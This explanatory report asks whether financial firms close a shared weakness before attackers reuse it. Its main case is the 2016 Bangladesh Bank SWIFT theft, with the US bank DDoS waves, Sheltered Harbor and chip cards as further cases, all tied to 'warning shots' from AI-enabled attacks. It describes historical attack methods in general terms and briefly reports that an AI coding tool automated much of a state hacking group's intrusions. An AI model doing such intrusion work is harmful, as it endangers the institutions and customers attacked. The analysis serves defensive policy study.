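# Do major cyber incidents make the financial sector harden quickly, and would AI-enabled attacks?

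## What would count as fast hardening across a sector?

Financial firms hold money and the records of who owns it, which makes them a frequent target for criminals and hostile states. In a chapter of the International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2024, Barbosa, Chen and colleagues found that almost one-fifth of the cyber incidents reported by organisations worldwide over two decades had hit the financial sector. Across all sectors the median direct loss was about $0.4 million, and no incident had yet destabilised a whole financial system. After larger attacks, the victims and their supervisors (the public authorities that oversee financial firms) usually promise improvements. In security, hardening means changing a system to make it more difficult to break into or quicker to restore. It is much less clear how often, and how soon, other firms with the same weakness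 harden their systems too.

The answer matters most to people who plan to act only after a first serious AI-enabled attack, meaning a cyberattack in which AI does a material part of the work. They are counting on a "warning shot", a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that prompts action in time to prevent worse. In *Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer admits seeing AI advance quickly and policy lag without being too concerned, on the assumption that some warning would come and "we'd figure it out". The Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, a 2026 opinion piece, describes the same habit in governments, which wait for an AI system to do serious harm and only then hold hearings and impose requirements.

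The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society open to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Anyone who waits is betting that, after the first attack, other institutions will fix the same weakness before attackers get to them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF note, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) advise against this bet and want the financial system strengthened before a systemic shock. Whether it is a bad bet depends on how sectors have behaved after earlier attacks.

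### How an attack on one firm concerns the others

To pay another bank, a bank sends an instruction over a shared network, and the receiving bank acts on it because it arrived through that network with the right credentials. An intruder who controls the computer that writes these instructions can order payments in the bank's name, as thieves did at Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. Banks also share operating systems, open-source code and cloud services, and many buy essential services from the same few suppliers. Adrian and colleagues treat shared software and shared suppliers as separate dangers. A flaw in shared software exposes many firms at once, and a shared supplier's failure can stop many firms even if their own systems are sound.

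A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses it, and a patch is a software change that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that defenders do not yet know about, so no patch exists when attackers first use it. The *Cyber Lexicon* (2023) from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, defines vulnerability more widely to include weaknesses in controls. A payment check that a single employee can skip would count, and the bank would have to fix it by changing how people work, because no patch could.

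After getting in through an exploit or with a stolen password, an attacker usually moves from machine to machine until they reach something valuable. The harm depends on what they do next. With access to the payment system, they can steal money. They can cause an outage with ransomware, which makes data or machines unusable until the victim pays. In November 2023, a ransomware attack on the US arm of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the country's largest bank, temporarily disrupted trading in US government bonds. Attackers can also copy customer records. The credit reporting agency Equifax lost data on about 150 million consumers in 2017 and paid more than $1 billion in penalties, according to *Rising Cyber Threats Pose Serious Concerns for Financial Stability*, an IMF article on beSpacific.

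Barbosa and colleagues describe three ways such harm can spread beyond the victim. Depositors may lose confidence and withdraw their money. The victim may provide a service that nobody else can quickly take over, which is the particular worry with financial market infrastructure, the shared systems that move and settle money and securities. The damage may also spread through financial and technical connections between firms.

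### Five stages of response

It helps to divide a sector's response to an attack into five stages, because evidence for one often passes as evidence for another.

| Stage | What happens | What an observer could measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Attention | Boards, supervisors and the press discuss the attack | Mentions in earnings calls, speeches and hearings |
| 2. Promises and rules | Firms announce plans and budgets; authorities issue guidance or law | Published commitments, rules, spending |
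| 3. Controls installed | Firms patch, reconfigure or add checks | Share of exposed firms with the control running |
| 4. Measured exposure falls | Fewer systems remain open to the method | Scans, audits and test attacks |
| 5. Losses from that method fall | Attackers who try it fail, or get away with less | Money, service time and records lost to the method |

Hardening starts at stage 3. The last two stages follow the distinction between vulnerability and consequence in Healey and Jain's *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (2025), which treats threat (what attackers do and can do) as a further category. Healey and Jain found that software had become measurably more secure and firms were detecting intruders sooner, yet most measures of damage had stayed high or risen. *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* (2026) proposes national statistics that would cover stages 3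 to 5: how many organisations adopt effective controls, how many known vulnerabilities remain in systems in use, and how often attacks succeed.

Stages 1 and 2 are the easiest to observe. Barbosa and colleagues show a surge in mentions of cyber risk in company earnings calls, and growing coverage in central bank reports and international policy papers. Meanwhile, the number of cyberattacks almost doubled from its level before the COVID-19 pandemic, though better reporting may explain part of the rise. But even attention isn't guaranteed. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, describes the response when the AI company Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state hacking group had used its Claude Code tool to automate 80 to 90% of the work in several successful operations. The news made front pages and led to a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and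 cloud computing, but attention then faded. A largely automated breach of nine Mexican government agencies soon afterwards got far less notice.

A sector can finish two stages and remain exposed. Suppose 100 banks use the same program to send payment files, and thieves exploit a flaw in it to rob one of them. The theft becomes public on day 0, and the program's maker releases a patch the same week. By day 5 the board of every other bank has discussed the theft. By day 30 the supervisor has asked all 99 for a plan, and by day 60 they have all sent one, with a budget. But installing the patch means stopping payments for a night and retesting every system that connects to the program, so most banks put it off until the next quarter. By day 75 only ten have installed it, and three of those have overlooked an old copy of the program on a backup server. A scan that day would find 92 of the 99 banks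 open to the same theft, and that evening the thieves rob a second bank.

### Fast compared with what

The 75 days in this example are the reuse time, which is the time between the first public attack and the next successful use of the same method against a peer. A peer is an organisation in the same sector that shares the victim's systems, suppliers or practices. A sector hardens fast if most of the exposed peers close the weakness within the reuse time.

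Let *F(t)* be the share of exposed peers that have fixed the weakness *t* days after the first attack became public, and let *R* be the reuse time. The sector was fast if *F(R)* > ½, meaning that its remediation half-life (the time it takes to fix half of the affected systems) was shorter than *R*. In the example, *F(75)* is 7/99, or about 7%, so the sector fails. If the software maker had pushed the patch out automatically and 70 banks had been safe by day 40, the sector would have passed, even if the thieves had still found a second victim among the remaining 29. The test is deliberately lenient because a single unprotected peer is enough to end the reuse time, so nearly every large sector would fail a test that required every peer to be safe.

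A simple fixed deadline of, say, three months would mean different things at different times, because the speed of attackers changes. Google researchers track the average time between the release of a patch and the first known use of the flaw. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, it was 63 days in 2018, minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, so attackers now typically start about a week before the patch exists. Defenders sped up over roughly the same period. Healey and Jain cite figures from Cobalt, a company that firms hire to test their security, whose clients took a median of 112 days to resolve serious vulnerabilities in 2017 and 37 days in a recent year. The two series cover different sets of flaws, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that defenders lost ground even though they became three times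 as fast. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that organisations that lag in security will need to repair flaws faster than today's best defenders do, because AI will let attackers develop exploits sooner.

Fast hardening is still possible even though the average is negative, because that average describes the first use of a flaw, often by a few groups, and the wider wave can come later. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software in 2025 before a patch existed, and Help Net Security reports that three more did so after the patches shipped in late July. A firm that patched at once was safe from the later groups' use of that flaw, provided the early groups had not already broken in. Where no patch exists, a firm can still disconnect the vulnerable server or isolate it from the rest of the network, and Adrian and colleagues particularly emphasize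 controls that limit how far an intruder can move. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) points out that firms can no longer assume they will have a grace period between learning of a flaw and facing attacks on it.

### Two hopes in one phrase

People who talk about warning shots hope for different results. A bank supervisor hopes that defenders will harden their systems. Many writers on catastrophic AI risk hope that governments and laboratories will restrain AI, for instance by halting the development of more capable models. Either could happen without the other. Every bank could patch its systems while AI companies carry on as before, or a government could license the most capable models while banks remain just as exposed.

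Hardening and restraint can also compete. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 analysis that favours a halt to frontier development, lists hostility towards continued AI development among the conditions for a warning shot to succeed, and one way it gives for that hostility to dissipate is a response that goes into resilience. *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a scenario in which AI companies respond to an AI-assisted bioweapon by asking for freedom to build better defensive AI. So if banks responded to an AI-enabled theft by buying AI security tools and closing the weakness within a week, a supervisor would be pleased, but by the standard of both sources the warning shot would have failed. The deadlines also differ, because hardening has to come before the method is used again, while restraint has to come before AI systems too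 dangerous to control are built.

### Problems of evidence

Many victims do not disclose attacks. Barbosa and colleagues list delays in reporting, fear for the firm's reputation and, in many countries, no duty to report. *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* adds that organisations define incidents differently and that no central body collects the figures nationally. This silence biases the test towards making the sector look faster than it was. If the second victim says nothing, the reuse time looks longer. If the first victim says nothing, peers have no warning to act on, and the same method may have succeeded against several of them before the measurement starts.

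Successful defence is even harder to see, because when a patched bank repels an intruder there is usually no loss and no news story. A quiet year after an attack may therefore mean that peers hardened or only that the attackers went elsewhere. If nobody ever reuses a method, the reuse time never ends, and a sector can pass the test however slowly it hardens. Only direct measurements of exposure, the fourth stage, can distinguish these cases. Barbosa and colleagues found that firms which had suffered an attack in the previous two years were 1.2 percentage points less likely to suffer another. They plausibly interpret this as learning, but attackers who prefer new targets could produce a similar number. The finding also concerns the victims, not their peers.

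Some of the improvement seen after an attack may already have been under way. Healey and Jain report that the share of applications free of the best-known classes of web security flaw rose from 32% to 52% between 2020 and 2025. Anyone who compared a sector before and after an attack in 2022 would probably have found better software afterwards and might have credited the attack. A fairer test is whether improvement sped up after the attack, or whether exposed peers improved more than firms that never had the weakness.

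Attackers also change methods. Fraudulent email fell to 6% of the intrusions that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, and Kutscher, in *M-Trends 2026*, links the decline to better automated controls. Voice phishing, in which the attacker telephones an employee or a help desk, for example to get a new password, rose to 11%. Losses from one method can therefore fall while total losses grow, and whether a sector has hardened depends on how broadly one defines "the same method". Firms made real progress against fraudulent email if it counts as a separate method, but if email and telephone deception count as one, attackers kept reusing it throughout.

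## Did banks harden after the 2016 Bangladesh Bank theft?

In February 2016 thieves took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank by sending payment orders in its name. More than 11,000 other institutions used the same message network, whose operator spent the following years pressing them to close the weakness. Most eventually reported that they had, but the first deadline for full compliance came almost three years after the theft. By then thieves had used the method again in Taiwan, Nepal, India and Chile.

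### How the theft worked

The network belongs to SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, a Belgian cooperative owned by its users. SWIFT carries messages but doesn't hold money. To pay someone abroad, a bank sends a SWIFT message to a foreign bank where it keeps an account, ordering the payment. The National Bank of Belgium, which leads the oversight of SWIFT, reports in *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services* (2024) that about 11,800 users in more than 200 countries sent an average of 47.6 million messages a day in 2023. Bangladesh Bank kept an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and sent its payment orders there through SWIFT.

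Each user writes and receives messages on its own computers. Bangladesh Bank used four computers and four servers for this, with no firewall and a connection to the internet, according to ISACA's *Lessons Learned From the Bangladesh Bank Heist*. Bangladeshi police told reporters that technicians had linked these machines to the country's system for large domestic payments and left them on a network with about 5,000 other central bank computers (Fortune, 2016). An intruder who got into any of those computers could try to reach the messaging machines.

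The thieves installed a program that recorded keystrokes, which gave them the passwords for SWIFT. On the evening of Thursday 4 February, as the Bangladeshi weekend began, they sent the New York Fed nearly three dozen orders worth $951 million. They also had to hide the orders from the bank's staff, because SWIFT's software at the bank stored every message in a database and a printer produced a paper copy. *Two bytes to $951m*, by the security company BAE Systems, analyses malware that the company linked to the theft. The malware changed two bytes of the running software so that a failed check counted as a pass, and it could then delete the records of the fraudulent orders. It also interfered with the printing, so on Friday the staff found that the printer was not working and the confirmations had not printed.

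Most of the orders failed by luck. The New York Fed held back thirty of them, worth about $850 million, largely because they named a bank branch on Jupiter Street in the Manila area, and "Jupiter" also appeared on a US sanctions list. Five orders worth $101 million went through. In one of these, for $20 million, the thieves had misspelled the name of a Sri Lankan charity, so a bank along the route queried the payment and Bangladesh Bank got the money back. The remaining $81 million reached the Philippines, where most of it disappeared into casinos. The sanctions match and the misspelling were unrelated to Bangladesh Bank's security, and other banks could not count on similar luck in a future attack.

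SWIFT's chief executive, Gottfried Leibbrandt, maintained that nobody had compromised its network or core messaging services, QA Financial reported. BAE Systems' findings support this. According to Dark Reading's *Malware At Root Of Bangladesh Bank Heist Lies To SWIFT Financial Platform*, the thieves exploited the bank's poorly secured local systems and then manipulated the SWIFT software running on them. The Bangladeshi police still blamed both the bank and SWIFT, and told Fortune that SWIFT should have pointed out the weaknesses before the theft. Because the weaknesses were in banks' own systems, SWIFT couldn't remove them by repairing its network. Thousands of banks had to change how they connected, secured and monitored those systems.

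### Two earlier attacks that peers did not hear about

The method was already at least a year old when thieves used it against Bangladesh Bank. In January 2015 thieves had used SWIFT to order transfers of about $12 million from Banco del Austro in Ecuador, and FinTech Futures' *Swift strikes back over three hack attacks* puts the bank's loss at around $9 million. In late 2015 Tien Phong Bank in Vietnam stopped an attempt to move a little over $1 million. Banco del Austro sued Wells Fargo, the US bank that had carried out the orders, but neither bank told SWIFT. Tien Phong Bank confirmed its case only in May 2016, two months after the Bangladesh theft became news. That month Leibbrandt said SWIFT knew of at least two other cases that used the same method.

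Because the theft in Ecuador was kept quiet, other banks lost about a year of warning. Judging by how long they took later, most would not have rebuilt their networks in that year. But they could have taken simpler steps, such as disconnecting the payment machines from the office network, or using a separate computer to compare each day's statement from the foreign bank with their own records. Bangladesh Bank might have done either. Thieves succeeded there 13 months after the theft in Ecuador, before most banks had heard of the method.

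### What SWIFT asked of its customers, and when

SWIFT's first moves were quick. According to Fortune, it told reporters in March 2016 that its staff would start calling banks to urge them to review their security, and in late April it issued a software update to help customers spot inconsistencies in their local message records. Customers had until 12 May to install it. The update was the fastest technical change of the episode, but it only helped banks notice tampering of the kind seen in Bangladesh and did not make their networks harder to break into.

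Leibbrandt presented the broader plan, the Customer Security Programme, in a speech in Brussels on 24 May. He said the theft would prove "a watershed event for the banking industry". Pinsent Masons reported his argument that banks should fear such thefts more than a retailer fears losing card details, because a bank that loses control of its payment channels can go out of business. He said the recent victims had survived because the thieves could move only part of their overseas assets. The plan included more sharing of information about attacks, stricter security requirements for the software that customers run, and better detection of unusual payments (SWIFT, 2016), but the binding part took longer.

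| Date | Step | Time since the theft |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May 2016 | SWIFT announces the programme | 3½ months |
| 27 September 2016 | SWIFT says that 16 controls will become mandatory | Nearly 8 months |
| April 2017 | SWIFT publishes the final controls | 14 months |
| 31 December 2017 | Customers must report which controls they meet | 23 months |
| 31 December 2018 | Customers must meet every mandatory control | 35 months |
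| 31 December 2021 | Customers must back their reports with an independent assessment | 71 months |

The first framework had 16 mandatory and 11 advisory controls, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2017). The controls closely matched the failures in Bangladesh. A bank had to separate its SWIFT machines from its general network, restrict their access to the internet, protect the passwords, and look for unusual activity in its systems and payment records. Security specialists already knew about these measures, and nearly all the time went into getting thousands of institutions to adopt them.

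SWIFT had limited means of forcing banks to comply, because it is a supplier whose power over them comes from contracts. It therefore relied partly on pressure between customers, and planned to let banks see each other's compliance status from January 2018, according to Finextra's *Swift to 'name and shame' banks who fail to meet security standards*. In 2018 users made nearly 25,000 requests to see such data, according to SWIFT's *Annual Review 2018*. SWIFT can also report a non-compliant customer to its supervisor, but it does not disconnect the customer, according to *Swift Customer Security Programme v2026* by the accounting firm BDO. The National Bank of Belgium, one of SWIFT's overseers, wrote in 2024 that supervisors had used the data less than expected, and that SWIFT had found it difficult to sign them up, in some cases because a country has several supervisors.

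### Thefts while the programme was under way

At the end of August 2016, SWIFT warned its customers in a letter that thieves had made further attempts since June and that some had succeeded. Thieves had therefore reused the attack less than six months after the Bangladesh theft became public. SWIFT had not yet published any controls, so it is very unlikely that half of the exposed banks had closed the weakness by then, and the sector almost certainly fails the test for fast hardening.

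The letter named no victims. Several later thefts became public in more detail, with approximate sums from the banks and authorities concerned.

| Victim | Date | Sum | Method compared with Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far Eastern International Bank, Taiwan | October 2017 | $60 million ordered, about $0.5 million lost | Same |
| NIC Asia Bank, Nepal | October 2017 | $4.4 million ordered, about $0.6 million lost | Same |
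| City Union Bank, India | February 2018 | $2 million ordered, $0.5 million of it blocked at once | Same |
| Mexican banks connected to SPEI | April–May 2018 | About $15 million lost | Similar, on a domestic payment system |
| Banco de Chile | May 2018 | About $10 million lost | Same, with an attack on other computers as cover |
| Cosmos Bank, India | August 2018 | About $13.5 million lost, $2 million of it through SWIFT | Mostly cash machines |

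The first three followed the Bangladesh pattern closely: intruders got into the bank's own systems and sent SWIFT orders that its foreign partners took for genuine. NIC Asia's attackers struck during a public holiday, and investigators found that staff had also used the computer reserved for SWIFT for other work. At City Union Bank, in neighbouring India, the attackers disabled the printer that produced the SWIFT confirmations. The bank still depended on that printer two years after the printer failure at Bangladesh Bank had been reported around the world.

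At Banco de Chile, the attackers distracted staff with malware that wrecked thousands of the bank's computers, then sent the fraudulent orders while they dealt with the damage. At Cosmos Bank, the attackers took most of the money through cash machines. They set up a false system that approved withdrawals in place of the bank's own, and accomplices used cloned cards to withdraw cash in more than two dozen countries. SWIFT's controls were never meant to stop such withdrawals, so only the roughly $2 million stolen through SWIFT orders counts as reuse of the Bangladesh method.

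The Mexican thefts used a different network, SPEI, which the country's central bank runs and through which Mexican banks pay each other in pesos within seconds. Attackers tampered with the software that several banks used to connect to SPEI and inserted orders to pay accounts opened by accomplices, who then withdrew the cash. As in Bangladesh, the central system stayed intact and the weakness was in the banks' connections to it. The attackers worked on different software and didn't need a foreign bank to carry out their orders, but a Mexican bank that had read about Bangladesh still had good reason to check the machines that wrote its payment orders. SWIFT's programme did not require it to check its connection to SPEI.

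All six cases fell between the publication of SWIFT's controls and the deadline for meeting them. A harsh reading is that SWIFT gave thieves 20 months in which every bank knew what to fix and none was yet required to have fixed it. But SWIFT had to get institutions in more than 200 countries to comply, many of them small and short of security staff, and a deadline that most of them missed might have achieved little. If the count starts from the thefts with named victims and ignores the August letter, the reuse time grows to about 19 months, and the sector may have passed. No one can tell whether it did, because nobody published the share of banks that met the controls in October 2017.

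### What an attestation proves

SWIFT's main evidence of progress is the attestation, a form in which a customer states which of the controls it meets. Attestation rates have been high from the start. SWIFT reported that 89% of customers had attested by the end of 2017 and 94% a year later. For 2019 it first gave 91% and later 93%. The rate was 89% for 2020 and 2021, and 86% at the end of 2023.

A bank can submit an attestation without meeting all the controls. In 2017, a bank that attested to failing half of them would still have counted towards the 89%, because the first deadline did not require full compliance, as Euromoney pointed out. Even now, a customer that does not meet a control can enter a date by which it will, according to SWIFT's *Customer Security Programme* page. The National Bank of Belgium reports that in 2023, 86% of customers had a valid attestation and 84% indicated that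 they met all the mandatory controls. It does not make clear whether the 84% is a share of all customers or only of those that attested. In the latter case, about 72% of all customers reported full compliance.

SWIFT often adds that the customers who attest send over 99% of its traffic. But share of traffic is the wrong measure for this kind of theft, because a thief needs only one badly protected bank with money in a foreign account. *Three years on from Bangladesh* (2019), SWIFT's review of the attacks it had investigated over the previous 15 months, found that all of the targets were smaller banks by number of cross-border payments. The 14% of customers that did not attest in 2023 amount to roughly 1,650 institutions.

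Until 2021, customers could also fill in the form without anyone checking it. SWIFT had planned to require independent assessments in 2020 but postponed the requirement because of the pandemic, according to its *Adjustments to the Customer Security Controls Framework (CSCF) cycles* (2020). Over 94% of the customers that attested for 2021 supplied an independent assessment, according to SWIFT's *Cybersecurity is a community effort* (2022). The assessor may be a separate department of the same bank, and about half of the customers with an assessment in 2023 used one. The assessment checks whether the bank has suitable controls in place but, unlike an audit, it doesn't test how well they worked over a period.

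Outside assessments suggest that banks' self-reports were too generous. *80% of major financial institutions failed their initial 2025 Swift CSP assessment* draws on more than 200 assessments that the consultancy Deloitte carried out that year. The failure rate fell to 10% after the institutions fixed the problems and Deloitte checked again. Deloitte sells help with compliance, and its clients may not be typical. The controls have also multiplied since 2017, so a bank that failed in 2025 might have passed the original list. Still, if large banks with money and advance warning fail at the first attempt, small banks that assessed themselves in 2018 probably missed a lot. The drop to 10% is more encouraging, since it shows banks changing their systems when an outsider checks them.

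The 2026 framework has 26 mandatory and 6 advisory controls. According to SWIFT's *Understand Controls*, SWIFT publishes a new version every July and gives customers up to 18 months to prepare, but it can issue an emergency version in response to an urgent threat. Some changes take longer. From 2026, banks must protect any new connection between their SWIFT machines and the internal systems that feed them payment data, usually by encrypting it. BDO expects the requirement to cover older connections only in 2028, twelve years after the theft.

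An attestation is therefore evidence that a bank compared its systems with a list of controls and, since 2021, that someone independent reviewed the comparison. This is evidence about the third stage of response, the installation of controls. There is almost no public evidence about the fourth, a measured fall in exposure. Nobody has published results from a series of test attacks on SWIFT users, run before and after the programme, that would show how many of them an intruder could still breach.

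### Did the losses fall?

The evidence is better for the last stage, losses from the method itself. In the five later cases that involved SWIFT, thieves stole roughly $15 million in total through its messages, compared with $81 million in Bangladesh alone. According to SWIFT's 2019 review, a typical fraudulent order was for ten million dollars or tens of millions until early 2018. After that the average fell to between $0.25 million and $2 million, presumably because large orders set off the banks' fraud detection. Recent attacks at the time of the review involved about ten orders each, so a whole attack would have been worth about $2.5 million to $20 million, compared with the $951 million that the thieves tried to steal in Bangladesh.

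Banks and investigators were also stopping attacks sooner. SWIFT found that in most cases they caught the intruders exploring the bank's computers, before the intruders could reach the payment system. When intruders did send payment orders, other banks along the route often blocked them. By then, SWIFT had introduced tools to help banks detect and stop fraudulent payments. One sends each bank a daily list of its payments over a separate channel. Malware on the bank's payment machines can't alter this list, which makes it harder to disable than the printer it replaces. Another tool can hold an unusual payment before it leaves the bank. It suits these thefts well because the vast majority of the fraudulent orders went through combinations of banks that the victim had not used in the previous two years.

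The thieves adapted as well. In Bangladesh they had relied on a long weekend to move the money before anyone could recall it. By 2019 accomplices were withdrawing stolen money within hours, and some attackers sent their payment orders during business hours to blend in with ordinary payments. A bank that reviewed its payments the next morning would have recovered much of the money under the old method, but perhaps none under the new one.

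In *Keep your cyber defences strong* (2021), SWIFT reported that the yearly sum targeted by attackers had fallen by 2020 to a third of its 2016 level, and that it now recovered "the vast majority" of funds targeted. The first claim is weaker than it sounds because the 2016 figure presumably includes the $951 million attempt on Bangladesh Bank. A third of that figure would still be more than $300 million, and that one attempt could account for most of the fall. Disruption Banking writes that attacks on SWIFT users continued at a similar rate in 2019 and 2020, which is consistent with many smaller attempts.

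Stronger evidence came later, when SWIFT told its overseers that no customer had reported a fraudulent message going out over the network between the start of 2021 and the National Bank of Belgium's 2024 report. If that is right, a method that had worked on several continents almost stopped causing losses about five years after it became well known. The finding depends on victims coming forward, and the Banco del Austro case shows that they may not. But a bank that loses money through SWIFT is now contractually required to report it, and the foreign bank that carried out the order would usually know about the loss too.

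It is harder to say how much of this the programme achieved. The timing fits, since by 2021 compliance had been mandatory for two years and the tools that hold or reveal unusual payments were in use. But in the same years, the North Korean hackers whom US prosecutors blamed for the Bangladesh theft turned increasingly to cryptocurrency firms, where a single theft has since brought in more than they had tried to take from Bangladesh Bank. Better defences at banks may have helped drive them there, but thieves who had found richer targets would have left the banks alone anyway.

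## When has finance closed a weakness quickly, and why?

SWIFT gave its customers almost three years to meet its controls. Large US banks moved much faster in autumn 2012, when attackers flooded their websites with traffic, and coped better with a second wave about three months later. Two other cases that optimists can cite took longer. US banks began keeping protected copies of account data after the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, and chip cards spread after the 2013 breach at the retailer Target, although the decision to adopt them came before the breach.

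### The 2012–13 attacks on US bank websites

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, thousands of computers contact a bank's website at once, leaving no capacity for real customers. The bank has to add capacity or filter out the junk traffic before it reaches the site. A software patch wouldn't stop the attack, because the attacker doesn't need to break into the bank or find a flaw in its software.

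In September 2012 a group calling itself the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters began announcing such attacks on US banks, in protest at a YouTube video about the Prophet Muhammad. US prosecutors later charged seven Iranians who worked for companies linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Seven Iranians* alleges attacks on 46 companies, mostly financial, on more than 176 days between December 2011 and May 2013. The attacks cut hundreds of thousands of customers off from their accounts and cost the banks tens of millions of dollars, but the attackers stole no customer data. According to Insurance Journal's *Cyber Attacks On Banks More Serious Than Public Realizes* (2013), the attackers used infected servers, which can send far more traffic than the infected personal computers behind most earlier floods.

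*Financial Sector Cyber Security*, a set of US government slides, shows that the first wave of attacks hit one institution at 10:17 in the morning on 18 September and another at 11:30. The attackers reused the attack in little more than an hour, too soon for any sector to harden, so the outcomes for later targets are more useful to compare. By 11 October the attackers had hit ten institutions and at least four had lost their websites, three of them between 25 and 27 September. The three institutions hit from 9 to 11 October all avoided a full outage, although one of them faced the heaviest traffic listed in the slides, 77 gigabits per second. The FBI had warned three institutions on 8 October.

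Robinson reports in *Breaking protocol* that banks bought much more bandwidth than they normally needed and rerouted traffic to alternative sites. The larger ones also installed equipment that separates good traffic from bad. Most of the biggest banks got their internet connections from both AT&T and Verizon, and Insurance Journal reports that the two companies began swapping techniques that autumn. An improvement at these two suppliers could therefore protect many banks at once.

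The banks also exchanged details of the attacking machines, partly through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC). This non-profit, founded in 1999 and funded mainly by its member firms, passes on warnings about threats. Members can report an attack anonymously (Johnson 2014, *Testimony of Doug Johnson*). If one bank identified a hostile server, the others could block it before it attacked them. An analyst told Robinson that at first the banks "weren't talking and they got hit hard". Even later the sharing was crude. SecurityWeek's *Brobot* describes small groups exchanging emails, early reports that listed harmless servers as attackers, and information that members received but were not allowed to act on.

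According to *Brobot*, the website-monitoring company Keynote Systems found that the banks' sites responded reliably 94.86% of the time during the first wave and 97.21% in a week of January 2013, during the second. SecurityWeek's *Banks Suffer Record Downtime From DDoS Attacks* reports that in six weeks of spring 2013, during a third wave, major banks' sites were down for a total of 249 hours. That was about 2% of the time, compared with 1% a year earlier. If Keynote's measures are comparable, the failure rate fell from about 5% to 3% to 2%, so the banks kept improving as the attack grew, but didn't get back to normal. By one estimate in *Brobot*, the network of hijacked servers tripled in size after January. The attackers had also begun to switch between functions of a website every few minutes instead of every few days.

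When the group announced a fourth wave in July 2013, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and PNC had no trouble, according to FOX Business' *Banks Deploy Shields to Block New Wave of Cyber Attacks*. A director at Radware, which sells protection against such attacks, saw "much less impact" than before and credited sharing among banks. The attackers may also have been trying less hard. The indictment dates the end of the near-weekly attacks to about May, and Iran, which elected a new president in June, was soon negotiating over its nuclear programme.

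The evidence of hardening mostly concerns large banks. NAFCU, a trade association for credit unions, reported during the third wave that the attacks were spreading to more organisations, and Robinson's experts expected attackers to turn to small banks that could not afford the same defences. American Banker's *Banks Lose Up to $100K/Hour to Shorter, More Intense DDoS Attacks* reported that at the end of 2014 the average flood was still larger than most community banks' connections could carry. Attackers still use floods. FS-ISAC's *DDoS* (2024) ranks finance as the top target in most of the world, but adds that floods seldom interrupt the internal operations of mature firms. Floods closed websites for hours in 2012, but those firms can now manage them.

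### Sheltered Harbor

A cyberattack can destroy bank records that would survive a flood. In November 2014 hackers erased Sony Pictures' systems and backups. Sony needed 27 days to restore basic operations, according to Sheltered Harbor's *Norges Overview Deck* (2025). The US Treasury and financial firms had started a series of joint exercises that year, called the Hamilton Series, and one exercise simulated the same attack on a bank. The participants concluded that if customers of one bank could not reach their money, the public might lose confidence in other banks.

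The industry responded with Sheltered Harbor, a scheme set up under FS-ISAC in 2016. Each member saves its customers' accounts, balances and recent transactions in a standard format, encrypts the copy and stores it away from its own network, where an intruder can't change it. If the bank can't recover quickly, another bank or a service provider loads the copy and gives customers access to their accounts. In *How 'Sheltered Harbor' Provides Safety from the Cyber Storm* (Keenan, 2017), a board member says the Sony attack "clearly was a huge warning". Keenan also mentions the Target breach and the Bangladesh theft, though the idea for the scheme predates the Bangladesh theft. Banks prepared for a destructive attack after seeing one in another industry, which is close to what people hope for from a warning shot.

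Membership grew quickly and then stopped growing, at least for deposits. The table combines figures from ABA Banking Journal (2016), Data Center Knowledge's *Wall Street Teams Up to Help Save Client Data in Cyber Attack*, Nelson's *Testimony of Bill Nelson* (2018), ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, Trade Group CEOs to Financial Institutions* (2019) and Sheltered Harbor's 2025 presentation.

| Date | Members' share of US retail deposit accounts | Members' share of US retail brokerage |
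|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Almost 60% of both combined | Almost 60% of both combined |
| Late 2017 | 70% | 60% of accounts |
| April 2018 | 69% | 56% of assets |
| March 2019 | 71% | 55% of assets |
| June 2025 | About 72% | About 70% of assets |

A few large banks hold most US accounts, so Sheltered Harbor could reach 70% of deposit accounts without persuading many institutions to join. In May 2019 the heads of six trade groups wrote to every US bank and credit union with "one simple message: Join Sheltered Harbor." Six years later the share of deposit accounts covered had risen by about one percentage point. The scheme had just over 150 participants in a country with nearly 9,000 banks and credit unions, although a participating service provider can cover many small institutions.

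These figures also count accounts at member firms that may not have had a working vault. In March 2017, when membership stood at roughly 60%, the organisers only hoped that most members would be using the system by the end of the year. They had also decided to let banks vouch for their own compliance, because small banks could not afford an outside auditor. Nobody has published the share of accounts that a bank could restore from its vault, and no US bank is publicly known to have needed to use its vault. After about ten years, the board decided to close the organisation and hand its standard to FS-ISAC, according to FS-ISAC's *Sheltered Harbor Announces Planned Wind-Down*. The standard remains available to members, but no separate body will recruit the rest of the sector.

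### Chip cards and the Target breach

In late 2013 thieves installed malware on Target's tills and copied the card data of tens of millions of customers. The data was valuable because a magnetic stripe holds the same information for every payment, so anyone who copies it can write it onto a blank card and use that card in shops.

A chip holds a secret key *K* that never leaves the card. For each payment, the shop's terminal sends the chip the amount *a* and a fresh random number *r*. The chip combines these with *K* and a counter *n*, which goes up by one each time, to compute a code *c* = *f*(*K*, *a*, *r*, *n*). The bank that issued the card can derive the same key, so it repeats the calculation and approves the payment only if the codes match. A thief who records one payment cannot reuse its code for the next or work out *K* from it. Chips would have made the data stolen from Target's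 tills much less useful for counterfeiting, though they would not have kept the malware off the tills. They also do not protect card numbers typed into a website.

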